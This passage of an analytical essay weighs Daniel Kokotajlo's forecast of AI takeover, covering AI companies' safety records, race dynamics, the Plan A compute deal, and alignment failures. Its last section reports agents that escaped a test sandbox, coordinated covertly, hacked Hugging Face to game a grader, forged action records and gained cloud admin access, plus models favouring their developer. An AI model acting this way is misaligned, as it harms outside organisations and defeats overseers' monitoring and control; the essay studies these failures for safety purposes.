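sure. The inputs are invented, and the result depends mostly on how often a purely commercial company would have done the same. It might have done so quite often. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is a bad product, and customers who give it access to their files could lose a lot of money. Jackson also mentions signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which would have been a commercial reason not to announce one.

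The cancellation was also a fairly easy test. The model failed evaluations that OpenAI had chosen itself, whereas the committee in AI 2027 has to act on an ambiguous suspicion. And the delay was short, since a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Kokotajlo thinks making superintelligence safe will probably take more than a year, and a company that gives up a month or two of sales might not give up that much of its lead.

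In AI 2027, the danger begins when a company uses a misaligned system for its own research, long before the public gets access to it. Jain said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as at release, but cancelling a release does not by itself stop employees from using the model. OpenAI said it would keep building future versions from the same base model while it worked on the failings. If Kokotajlo is right about hidden failures, a later version could pass the tests without proving that OpenAI had fixed those failings.

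Jackson contrasts the cancellation with less flattering conduct from the same months. OpenAI repeatedly failed to keep its models contained, and its agents attacked outside organisations. When the agents got into Australian government medical data, the company seemingly didn't tell officials for weeks. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. OpenAI's caution about releases seems to have improved faster than its security and its willingness to report accidents.

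### What the founders wrote in private

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit mission. The case, Musk v. OpenAI, made many private emails and notes public. In September 2017, during negotiations over a new corporate structure, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman that he and Brockman were afraid Musk would end up with absolute control over AGI. He also asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it related to his political goals. In private notes from the same year, Brockman wondered what would bring his wealth to a billion dollars, and wrote that it would be wrong to turn the nonprofit into a company without Musk. OpenAI has said that Musk's side quoted the notes selectively.

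The documents show that the founders worried about an AI-based dictatorship, but also wanted money and influence and suspected one another of wanting them too much. This is some evidence for the danger Kokotajlo ranks second, that a few people will use AI to gain lasting power. The documents are less relevant to whether OpenAI would ignore evidence of misalignment. They are also about nine years old, and each side in a lawsuit picks the extracts that help it.

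Later criticism of Altman also came from people who had worked closely with him. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos in which Sutskever and Dario Amodei, among others, recorded alleged deceptions while they were at OpenAI. Both men now have a reason to want OpenAI to look bad, because they founded rival companies, but they wrote the memos before doing so. Tech Brew reports that an OpenAI representative answered "That’s not, like, a thing" when the New Yorker asked to speak to the company's researchers who worked on existential safety.

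### One company or all of them

Nearly all of this evidence is about OpenAI, while Kokotajlo's forecast covers whichever companies are leading when AI research becomes automated. An exit agreement at OpenAI is almost no evidence of how Google would treat a deceptive model. Kokotajlo also distinguished between the companies in 2024. In their letter about SB 1047, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had asked for specific changes to the bill and then concluded that it was probably beneficial on balance. They wrote that OpenAI had chosen to "fearmonger and offer excuses".

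Anthropic's record is mixed. Like OpenAI, it made some departing employees sign non-disparagement terms that they weren't allowed to mention, although even people who objected to this generally thought OpenAI's terms were worse. More recently, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

Former employees have given two explanations for why companies take risks. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, who led safety work at OpenAI, as saying that even if one company truly wants to develop AGI responsibly, others can cut corners to catch up, which pushes all of them to speed up. According to Fortune (2026), Jacob Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that OpenAI staff had not really taken in what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race".

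Adler's argument, which Kokotajlo also makes, applies to any company with strong rivals, so it generalises much better than the story of the exit papers. Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI mainly supports his separate claim that a company may waste the little time competition leaves it.

His forecast doesn't require every company to be reckless, however. Suppose five companies are close to the front and each has an 80 percent chance of stopping when it finds serious warning signs. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all five would stop is

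0.8⁵ = 33%.

In reality, the companies' decisions would affect one another. If the leader publicly halted, alarmed governments might restrain the others, or the others might overtake it. A company far enough behind might not yet have a system dangerous enough to matter. Still, a good record at one or two companies is much less reassuring about the whole industry than about those companies. OpenAI's cancelled release illustrates this. Jackson expected Anthropic to be tempted to take advantage of the delay, and thought Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, which were trying to catch up, had even stronger incentives to do so.

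## Whether competitors and governments will slow down

When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it gave its rivals time to catch up. A company that expects a delay to help its rivals may race even if its leaders would rather be careful, and a government can reason the same way about another country.

### Two developers who would rather wait

Suppose two developers each choose between going slowly and racing. Each would most like both to go slowly, because that is safest. The worst result for either is to go slowly while the other races ahead.

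| | The other goes slowly | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 4 |

If each knew that the other would go slowly, both would do so. But neither can see what happens inside the other's laboratory. Let p be the chance, in one developer's opinion, that the other goes slowly. Going slowly is then the better choice only if

10p > 8p + 4(1 − p),

which means that p must be above two-thirds. A developer who thinks the other is 60 percent likely to hold back will race. If the other thinks the same, both end up with 4 when they could have had 10. More rivals make this worse. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each of four rivals, and thinks they decide independently, is only 66 percent sure of all four, which is just too low.

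Inspections would solve this version of the problem, because each developer could see that the other was holding back. They wouldn't be enough if a developer preferred winning to safety. If racing alone scored 12 instead of 8, that developer would race whatever the other did. To prevent this, the other would have to be able to detect the race and respond quickly, so that nobody could win by racing alone and the choice would be between both going slowly and both racing.

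The heads of the leading companies say they belong in the first version. Kokotajlo's *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, the text of his opening statement to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September, points out that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". He added that they hadn't meaningfully done so. Their behaviour is consistent with the example, but also with some of them mainly wanting to win.

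A government can make all the companies in its country slow down at once, but no authority can do that to both the United States and China, and each also has to worry about the other's military. Each side's beliefs about the other may matter more than the truth. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that Americans have misread China's priorities since 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Even if that is right, an American government that believes it is in a race will speed up, and China will then have a good reason to do the same.

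### What a six-month lead is worth

Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast in August 2026 that American companies are about six months ahead of Chinese ones. A country that insists on staying ahead can therefore delay by at most six months, and he thinks making superintelligence safe will probably take more than a year. A single company has even less time to spare, since the leading American company was at most two months ahead of its nearest rival at the end of 2025.

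Winning the race would not solve the problem either. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks people who want to race what they would do after reaching AGI a year or two before China. China would catch up unless the winner used that time to stop it permanently, and doing so by force could start a war.

China has much less computing power than the United States, however. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, from November 2026, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but the AI Futures Project assumes a similar ratio between the two countries. In its AI 2040 scenario, before any deal, the United States has 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and China has 8 percent.

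China is only six months behind the United States, with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this is because Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress. Slowing the American companies would therefore slow the Chinese ones too.

If American companies could keep their methods secret, their lead might give them much more than six months. Kokotajlo guesses that research with a tenth of the computing power goes about a third as fast. If the United States could get from automated AI research to superintelligence in 12 months, and China started 6 months later with a tenth of the computing power, China would need 36 months and finish in month 42. The United States could spend 30 extra months on safety and still finish at the same time as China.

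This is a serious objection to Kokotajlo's view that the United States can slow down by only a few months without a deal. It fails if China steals the models, as it does in AI 2027, or builds enough chips of its own. It also doesn't apply to a company whose main rival is another American company with as many chips. The race between American companies may therefore leave the least time for safety, though the US government could stop that race without China's agreement.

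Kokotajlo has come to think that the United States should regulate AI at home first and then invite China to match its rules. He told Lawfare that one thing he may regret about AI 2040 is that almost nothing important happens in it before the two countries make a deal.

### A deal that both sides can check

In AI 2040, a deal called Plan A delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its four principles are to buy time, publish the research, let many companies and countries catch up, and make the progress reversible.

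The agreement starts with chips, because training powerful AI takes enormous numbers of them. Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. The two governments would tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and send auditors to check. Most existing chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as power plants produce, so they are hard to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through sales records. The authors think investigators could find 98.5 percent.

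The chips would then go to data centres that both countries could inspect. Some of the monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop. According to 80,000 Hours, the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

Data centres that serve customers would stay private, so inspectors wouldn't read people's conversations with chatbots. The connections between the chips in these centres would be so slow that training a new model there would be extremely inefficient. Companies would do their research and training at other sites, with inspectors from several countries, and would publish what happened there.

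Kokotajlo likes this openness for several reasons. Outside scientists could notice a dangerous training method, so safety would not depend on a small regulator that might lack expertise or give in to the companies. A company would also find it harder to secretly train a chatbot to favour a political candidate. Publication removes much of the reward for racing, because everyone can copy a new discovery. In the scenario, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Each country regulates its own companies and checks on everyone else's, without a global regulator in charge.

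The governments raise a shared limit on AI capability step by step, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the top human experts. They can extend the pause if nobody has solved alignment. Life would still change very quickly. The authors expect countries to stop their economies from more than doubling each year, and they expect only 8 percent of Americans to have jobs by 2036 or 2037.

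China might agree because it is losing and would be better off with an enforced tie. Its leaders may also share the fear of losing control. Alexander gives several reasons why the two countries shouldn't stop for good. Agreements break down. For example, Russia suspended New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. A secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips could become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade. And as chips and algorithms improve, a small laboratory may eventually be able to train a dangerous AI.

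The fourth principle deals with what happens if the deal breaks down. Both countries would by then have far more chips than when they signed it, and could race much faster. The plan therefore gives each country a switch that destroys the other's new data centres. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily seize them, and China would build its own in Canada. The plan's name for this is mutually assured compute destruction. Kokotajlo argues that frightened governments might otherwise fire missiles at each other's data centres, and that a switch is less likely to start a world war.

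### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts the switch would work. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. In AI 2040, the world has about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. If the deal collapses, that computing power can drive an intelligence explosion.

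Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the computing power makes the explosion about five times faster. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the speedup was more like three times. The table shows how long an explosion would last under each assumption if one in 2030 would have taken a year.

| Year the deal collapses | Five times faster | Three times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 15 days | 41 days |
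| 2040 | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

The danger is less extreme under Kokotajlo's figure of 41 days, but governments would still have very little time to react. Published research adds to the problem because companies may study and publish training methods that the governments consider too dangerous to use, and a country that broke the deal could start using them all at once.

Davidson sees three ways the switch could fail. Inspectors might take several days to notice a violation, by which time the explosion could be over. The country that cheated might have disabled the switches and sent troops to defend its data centres. His biggest worry is that the other country would decide not to use the switch.

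Fear of retaliation deters nuclear-armed countries from attacking each other. In Plan A, the same fear would discourage a country from enforcing the deal. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own new ones as well. Both countries would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy, because otherwise the cheater could quickly rebuild. China would also hesitate because both countries keep their old chips in storage, and destroying the new ones would reduce China's computing power from more than half of America's to about a tenth.

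Davidson suggests, among other fixes, letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but it would give AI control of weapons, when the threat is meant to prevent an AI takeover.

Davidson's main alternative is to limit chips and let software improve slowly. If that turned out to be a mistake, governments could add more chips later, which is much easier than persuading them to destroy factories. The drawback is safety, because developers with less computing power may need smaller models whose reasoning nobody can read, instead of large models that reason in readable text. Secret projects can also get leaked software more easily than they can get factories. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but leans towards starting with software. He also worries that Plan A would let China catch up and perhaps win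 if the deal failed, though he is still sympathetic to the plan overall.

Davidson's objection matters less to someone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo, as Davidson partly acknowledges. Kokotajlo already puts the risk of takeover in a race at 90 percent, so a faster race could add at most 10 points. For Ryan Greenblatt, who puts it at 45 percent, a failed deal could be much worse than no deal. But both should worry that the extra chips make cheating more tempting, which makes the deal more likely to fail. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites *AI 2040*'s own estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years.

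*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also criticizes the plan for having no procedure to settle disputes before somebody presses the switch, and asks whether the countries would regularly have a Cuban Missile Crisis. The plan's authors left these arrangements loose on purpose and would welcome a better design. Adding a dispute procedure seems easier than giving China a reason to destroy most of its own economy.

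### Selective optimism

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve the plan before its publication, criticised the finished scenario in an essay called "Selective optimism". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* summarises Ngo's argument that the scenario is an optimistic forecast and that readers can't easily tell which events the authors want and which they included for realism. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the two. Mowshowitz adds that anyone who tells a story about the future has to choose one path.

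Ngo also objects to describing AI as a race with China. The first country to build superintelligence may lose control of it, and then nobody would win. If leaders believed that, racing alone in the earlier example might be worth only 4 points instead of 8. A developer would then go slowly if it thought the other was more than 40 percent likely to do so, instead of 67 percent. Convincing governments of the danger could therefore partly replace inspections.

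Larsen answered that people in Washington already think of AI as a race, so the authors have to start there. The Senate hearing at which Kokotajlo testified supports Larsen's point, because senators disagreed about whether slowing down would hand China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). But Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right, and that his own team might be making the race seem more inevitable by talking about it, even though they do so to propose a way out.

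Friedman makes a more basic complaint, that a scenario can't test whether a policy would survive politics if it assumes that politicians adopt the policy. The authors call Plan A a recommendation and think it is unlikely to happen. His criticism is therefore a good reason to doubt the plan, but it doesn't weaken Kokotajlo's 70 percent estimate, which should be higher if a deal is even less likely than he thinks.

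Nate Soares would rather stop the work altogether. He called Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen, but he doubts it would work as written. He still thinks attempting it might produce evidence that convinces leaders to shut everything down.

### Signs of restraint in 2026

Kokotajlo became more hopeful about governments during the summer. The Lawfare interviewer said in August that after the Hugging Face hack in July, Kokotajlo had raised his odds of Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and lowered his odds of an unrestrained race from 30 to 20 percent. He was also encouraged by a petition in which 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for governments to have the power to slow AI down. OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the petition.

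These changes should hardly affect his overall estimate. If 3 of the 10 percentage points taken from the race go to Plan A, which has a 25 percent risk, and the other 7 go to courses with a risk of about 65 percent, the estimate falls by about 4 points.

In his Senate testimony, Kokotajlo asked for two things that don't require a deal with China. The first was much more openness. He said several groups of AI agents had gone rogue, but OpenAI had let METR investigate only one incident and had given it six days on site. He also asked the companies to use less of their computing power to improve AI. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for research and development, and suggested cutting this to, for example, 10 percent. They could use the rest for safety research or to serve customers more cheaply.

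By his own rule of thumb, using a fifth as much computing power would make research take a little over twice as long. That would stretch a one-year intelligence explosion to about two years, which is a large gain for a domestic rule. But if a company's total computing power tripled every year, the amount it used for research would return to its old level in about a year and a half, so Congress would have to keep lowering the limit.

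Congress has not settled on an approach. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, asked why companies shouldn't have to pay for the damage their AI does. Altman had declined his invitation to testify. A week earlier, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) described a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Liability would make careless companies pay for accidents, but it would not deter a company that expects to win everything, and it could not be enforced after a disaster that left nobody to sue.

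On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No particular incident had prompted the delay. The company would also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published in December, the AI Futures Project modelled the effect of Anthropic's training delay. Its forecasters' median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about one day for every 17 days of delay. The small effect isn't surprising, since Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and its rivals haven't stopped.

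The delay may still do some good. Anthropic can use the six weeks to improve its security, and a rival that sees it hold back has slightly more reason to do the same. But a shift of two or three days is too small to see in the trend of progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI, which Kokotajlo had told the Senate would bend downwards in a real slowdown.

On 18 September subscribers to several chatbots filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing down, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work did not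 have to wait for one.

The subscribers may lose, but the threat of such suits makes it riskier for companies to give one another the assurances they would need to slow down. In November, most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A slowdown required by law would avoid much of the problem, because the companies would not have to make a deal with one another.

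The US government has shown that it can act quickly on AI. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the United States now licenses AI models in practice, even though the president's June order on AI disclaims any licensing requirement.

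This is evidence that governments will do more than watch. But the controls apply to releases, and a company that can't sell a model can still use it for its own research, perhaps with more computing power left over to do so. A rule like the one he proposed to the Senate would be much more useful.

The United States and China have begun to discuss the problem. After a summit in September, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the US government had announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In early October, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would propose a warning system for such incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

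Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China said in its account that AI should always stay under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

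The talks make a deal somewhat more likely than it was when AI 2040 came out in July, because neither government now treats the subject as science fiction. A channel for reporting accidents could also help prevent a war if an AI from one country attacked something in the other. But each government would still have to take the other's word for what its companies are building. Plan A needs inspectors in the data centres by about 2029, and it estimates that some of their equipment is still a year or two from being ready.

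## Whether alignment would fail in the time available

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AIs are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. He compared them with nuclear weapons, saying that a country's own warheads are extremely unlikely to blow up on it by accident, but that people have vastly less control over their AIs.

For AIs to turn on people, training has to give them goals that lead them to do so, and developers have to miss the fault or fail to repair it while they still can. Call the chance of such goals g, the chance that developers notice them in time n, and the chance that they then repair the fault f. The chance of failure is

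g × (1 − n × f).

If, for illustration, g is 80 percent and n and f are both 60 percent, the result is 51 percent, just enough for "more likely than not". For the result to reach Kokotajlo's 90 percent risk of takeover in a full race, developers could have only about a 5 percent chance of both noticing the fault and repairing it, even if g were 95 percent.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented failure so far happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was using a very hard test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. Each running copy of a model, or agent, was supposed to work alone and without the internet. Instead, agents found a way to leave one another messages, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face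 incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

OpenAI asked METR and the safety group Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The trouble usually began with agents whose task was impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI calculated that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

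Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, reported that the models hacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Investigators later found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated grader worked, because they believed it would read their records and reject those answers. OpenAI's grader didn't make that check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

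The agents knew that their actions were unethical and outside their task. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in anyway. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another posted permission and a six-minute deadline. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

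OpenAI said the incident should never have happened and called it a "warning shot". It also wrote that loss-of-control incidents are possible with models as capable as today's.

Kokotajlo thinks this was one. He told 80,000 Hours that none of its components was new, because models had already disobeyed instructions, cheated, covered up their cheating, and, when told to, hacked out of test environments. This time a model combined them in a real attack nobody had asked for. He expects the same kind of failure to be catastrophic once AIs are running a war.

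OpenAI lost control of its agents in the sense that, for about eight days after the break-in, they did things nobody at the company wanted, and the people who could have stopped them didn't know. Once the security team understood what was happening, it began shutting down the tests, and the company locked the model away. This temporary loss of control is much less serious than what Kokotajlo predicts, but eight days could be too long if the system were able to do something irreversible.

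### What training rewards

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model, using monitors that read models' written reasoning. Attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of the model's tools became more common as the run went on, as did serious cases of agents sharing information when they were supposed to work separately. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software used an unknown flaw to copy the original and received a high reward.

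This resembles the flawed exercises that Kokotajlo blames for misalignment. OpenAI says only that rewarding such behaviour "may have contributed" to the break-in, which seems the right degree of confidence. A firmer test would be to train the same model without those rewards and see whether it still broke out.

The problem extends across models and companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that, during the institute's own tests, agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task.

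Claude models also broke into outside systems four times during security tests. The testers had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. That makes the models' behaviour easier to excuse, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

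Kokotajlo also described a subtler example to 80,000 Hours. Researchers asked Claude to advise people choosing between a job they would care about more and one that paid better. When the better-paid job was at Anthropic rather than OpenAI, Claude was more likely to recommend it and to find research supporting that recommendation. The difference wasn't huge, and presumably nobody at Anthropic had asked for it.

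All this is strong evidence that present training methods produce behaviour developers don't want, but weaker evidence that they produce lasting goals. When OpenAI later tested models with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold. A lasting goal of breaking out would presumably be less sensitive to a change of instructions.

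However, some of the agents started to look more ambitious. They stopped working on their own tasks and began gaining access and gathering information that might be useful to the group. This is a mild version of the behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares expect from a superintelligence. But the agents' goal was a test score, which they pursued for days, so the incident doesn't settle whether longer work will produce longer-term goals.

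### What developers notice

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem earlier. An agent left the first message during training on 12 May, and one of the company's teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet in late May. On 5 July the security team began investigating a related failure and fixed the flaws it knew about, but the people in charge didn't know about the message board. The tests resumed, and the agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI, and they eventually gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

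The outside investigators couldn't say much about these missed warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July.

OpenAI missed this largely because it didn't run its existing monitors, which read its models' reasoning, on these tests. The company found afterwards that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is good news, but such monitoring depends on agents writing down what they are doing, as these did. At least 20 percent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small successful forgeries. The agents didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning, but they were trying to fool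 an automated grader rather than people. A system that wanted to fool people would have a reason to disguise its reasoning too.

Models' reasoning may not stay readable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected. Jack Lindsey writes in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors the company runs, but that the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

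Anthropic had trouble finding its own incidents too. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the four cases. The company found the fourth, a January break-in, in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The review found the same four cases and nothing similar or worse.

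Such a large search is reassuring about break-ins, but much less so about a model that behaves well because it suspects a test, since its transcripts would contain no bad act to find.

### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic regularly assesses the risks from its own models. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the chance that a model would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic attributed the change to the break-ins.

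Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

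The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, although it removed nothing.

The structure of Anthropic's argument helps to explain their doubts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely". It gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, how Anthropic trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. Each reason alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support the stronger conclusion only if they can't easily all be wrong at once. A model that recognised tests could undermine several of them at the same time, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations.

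Kokotajlo could accept everything in METR's review without lowering his estimate. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, its safety is almost no evidence about whether a superintelligence would be safe. The review would be much better evidence against his estimate if the reviewers had found that Anthropic's alignment training explained the low risk.

### How long repairs take

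OpenAI's response to the break-in was serious and expensive. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It also moved staff to security and alignment, and its largest planned training run was still on hold more than five weeks after it discovered the incident. New training rewards agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

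The results so far are mixed. GPT-6 Astra still made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and the company shelved the next version. Much of Astra's training probably took place before the repairs, so these results don't prove the repairs failed. They do show that a company can know about a fault, have strong reasons to fix it and still be working on it two months later. Even a government institute that wasn't competing with anyone needed about two months after its own incident to improve security and resume most of its tests.

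Two months matter more when AI progress is faster. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) summarises a letter about this that the AI Security Institute sent to the British prime minister in November. According to the summary, AI models now lead 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February, and METR estimates that models are improving about twice as fast as before as a result. At that speed, spending six months on a repair puts developers as far behind as spending a year did before, unless AI speeds up the repairs as well.

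Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning. It said in August that its models hadn't reached that point, though it was less confident of this than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already reached it, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

If AI goes through several new designs before superintelligence, as Kokotajlo expects, developers will also need more than one repair. Suppose there are five such generations, and developers have a 90 percent chance of fixing what matters in each before they build the next. The chance that they succeed all five times is

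0.9⁵ = 59%.

This is too pessimistic if people can survive some of the failures. OpenAI's failure in July killed nobody, and the company learned a good deal from it. The risk depends on how many generations will be capable enough that people can't recover from a mistake. Fast progress increases the risk because it leaves fewer weak generations to learn from. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, described the attack as a major warning shot that might be the last.

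### The hopeful evidence and his replies

The observed behaviour of AI models gives some grounds for optimism. The instructions and safeguards OpenAI uses for its customers greatly reduced its models' tendency to attack other systems, and Anthropic found only four serious break-ins in an enormous number of transcripts. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack even when nearly all the others had joined. One would not expect these results if training mostly produced systems hostile to people.

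Kokotajlo replies that people can control today's AIs, to the extent that they can, because they have had time to get to know them and because the systems aren't very smart. In a race, he expects people to face new kinds of systems that another AI invented the week before, based on an earlier design that people didn't understand either. They would depend on the AIs' own explanations of what they were doing. Experience with Claude or ChatGPT might then be of little use.

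This is a good reason not to extrapolate very far from present behaviour. But it also makes his view hard to test, because bad behaviour supports it and good behaviour is only very weak evidence against it. A company could run a fair test by training a model with a hidden bad goal and seeing whether a separate team could find it, using a model as capable as the ones it was checking. If such teams kept succeeding as models improved, Kokotajlo would have less reason to expect developers to miss real misalignment.

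Developers have also caught faults before releasing a model. Besides shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI paused another unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. Kokotajlo answers that the catastrophic failures may be the ones that stay hidden. He is right that the number of faults developers catch doesn't show how many they miss. Still, each fault they catch gives them a chance to learn what caused it, and some of those lessons should apply to faults they haven't seen.

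His other reply, that repeated repairs would take too long, depends more on competition than on alignment. If companies had two or three years to spare, a series of delays would be much less worrying.

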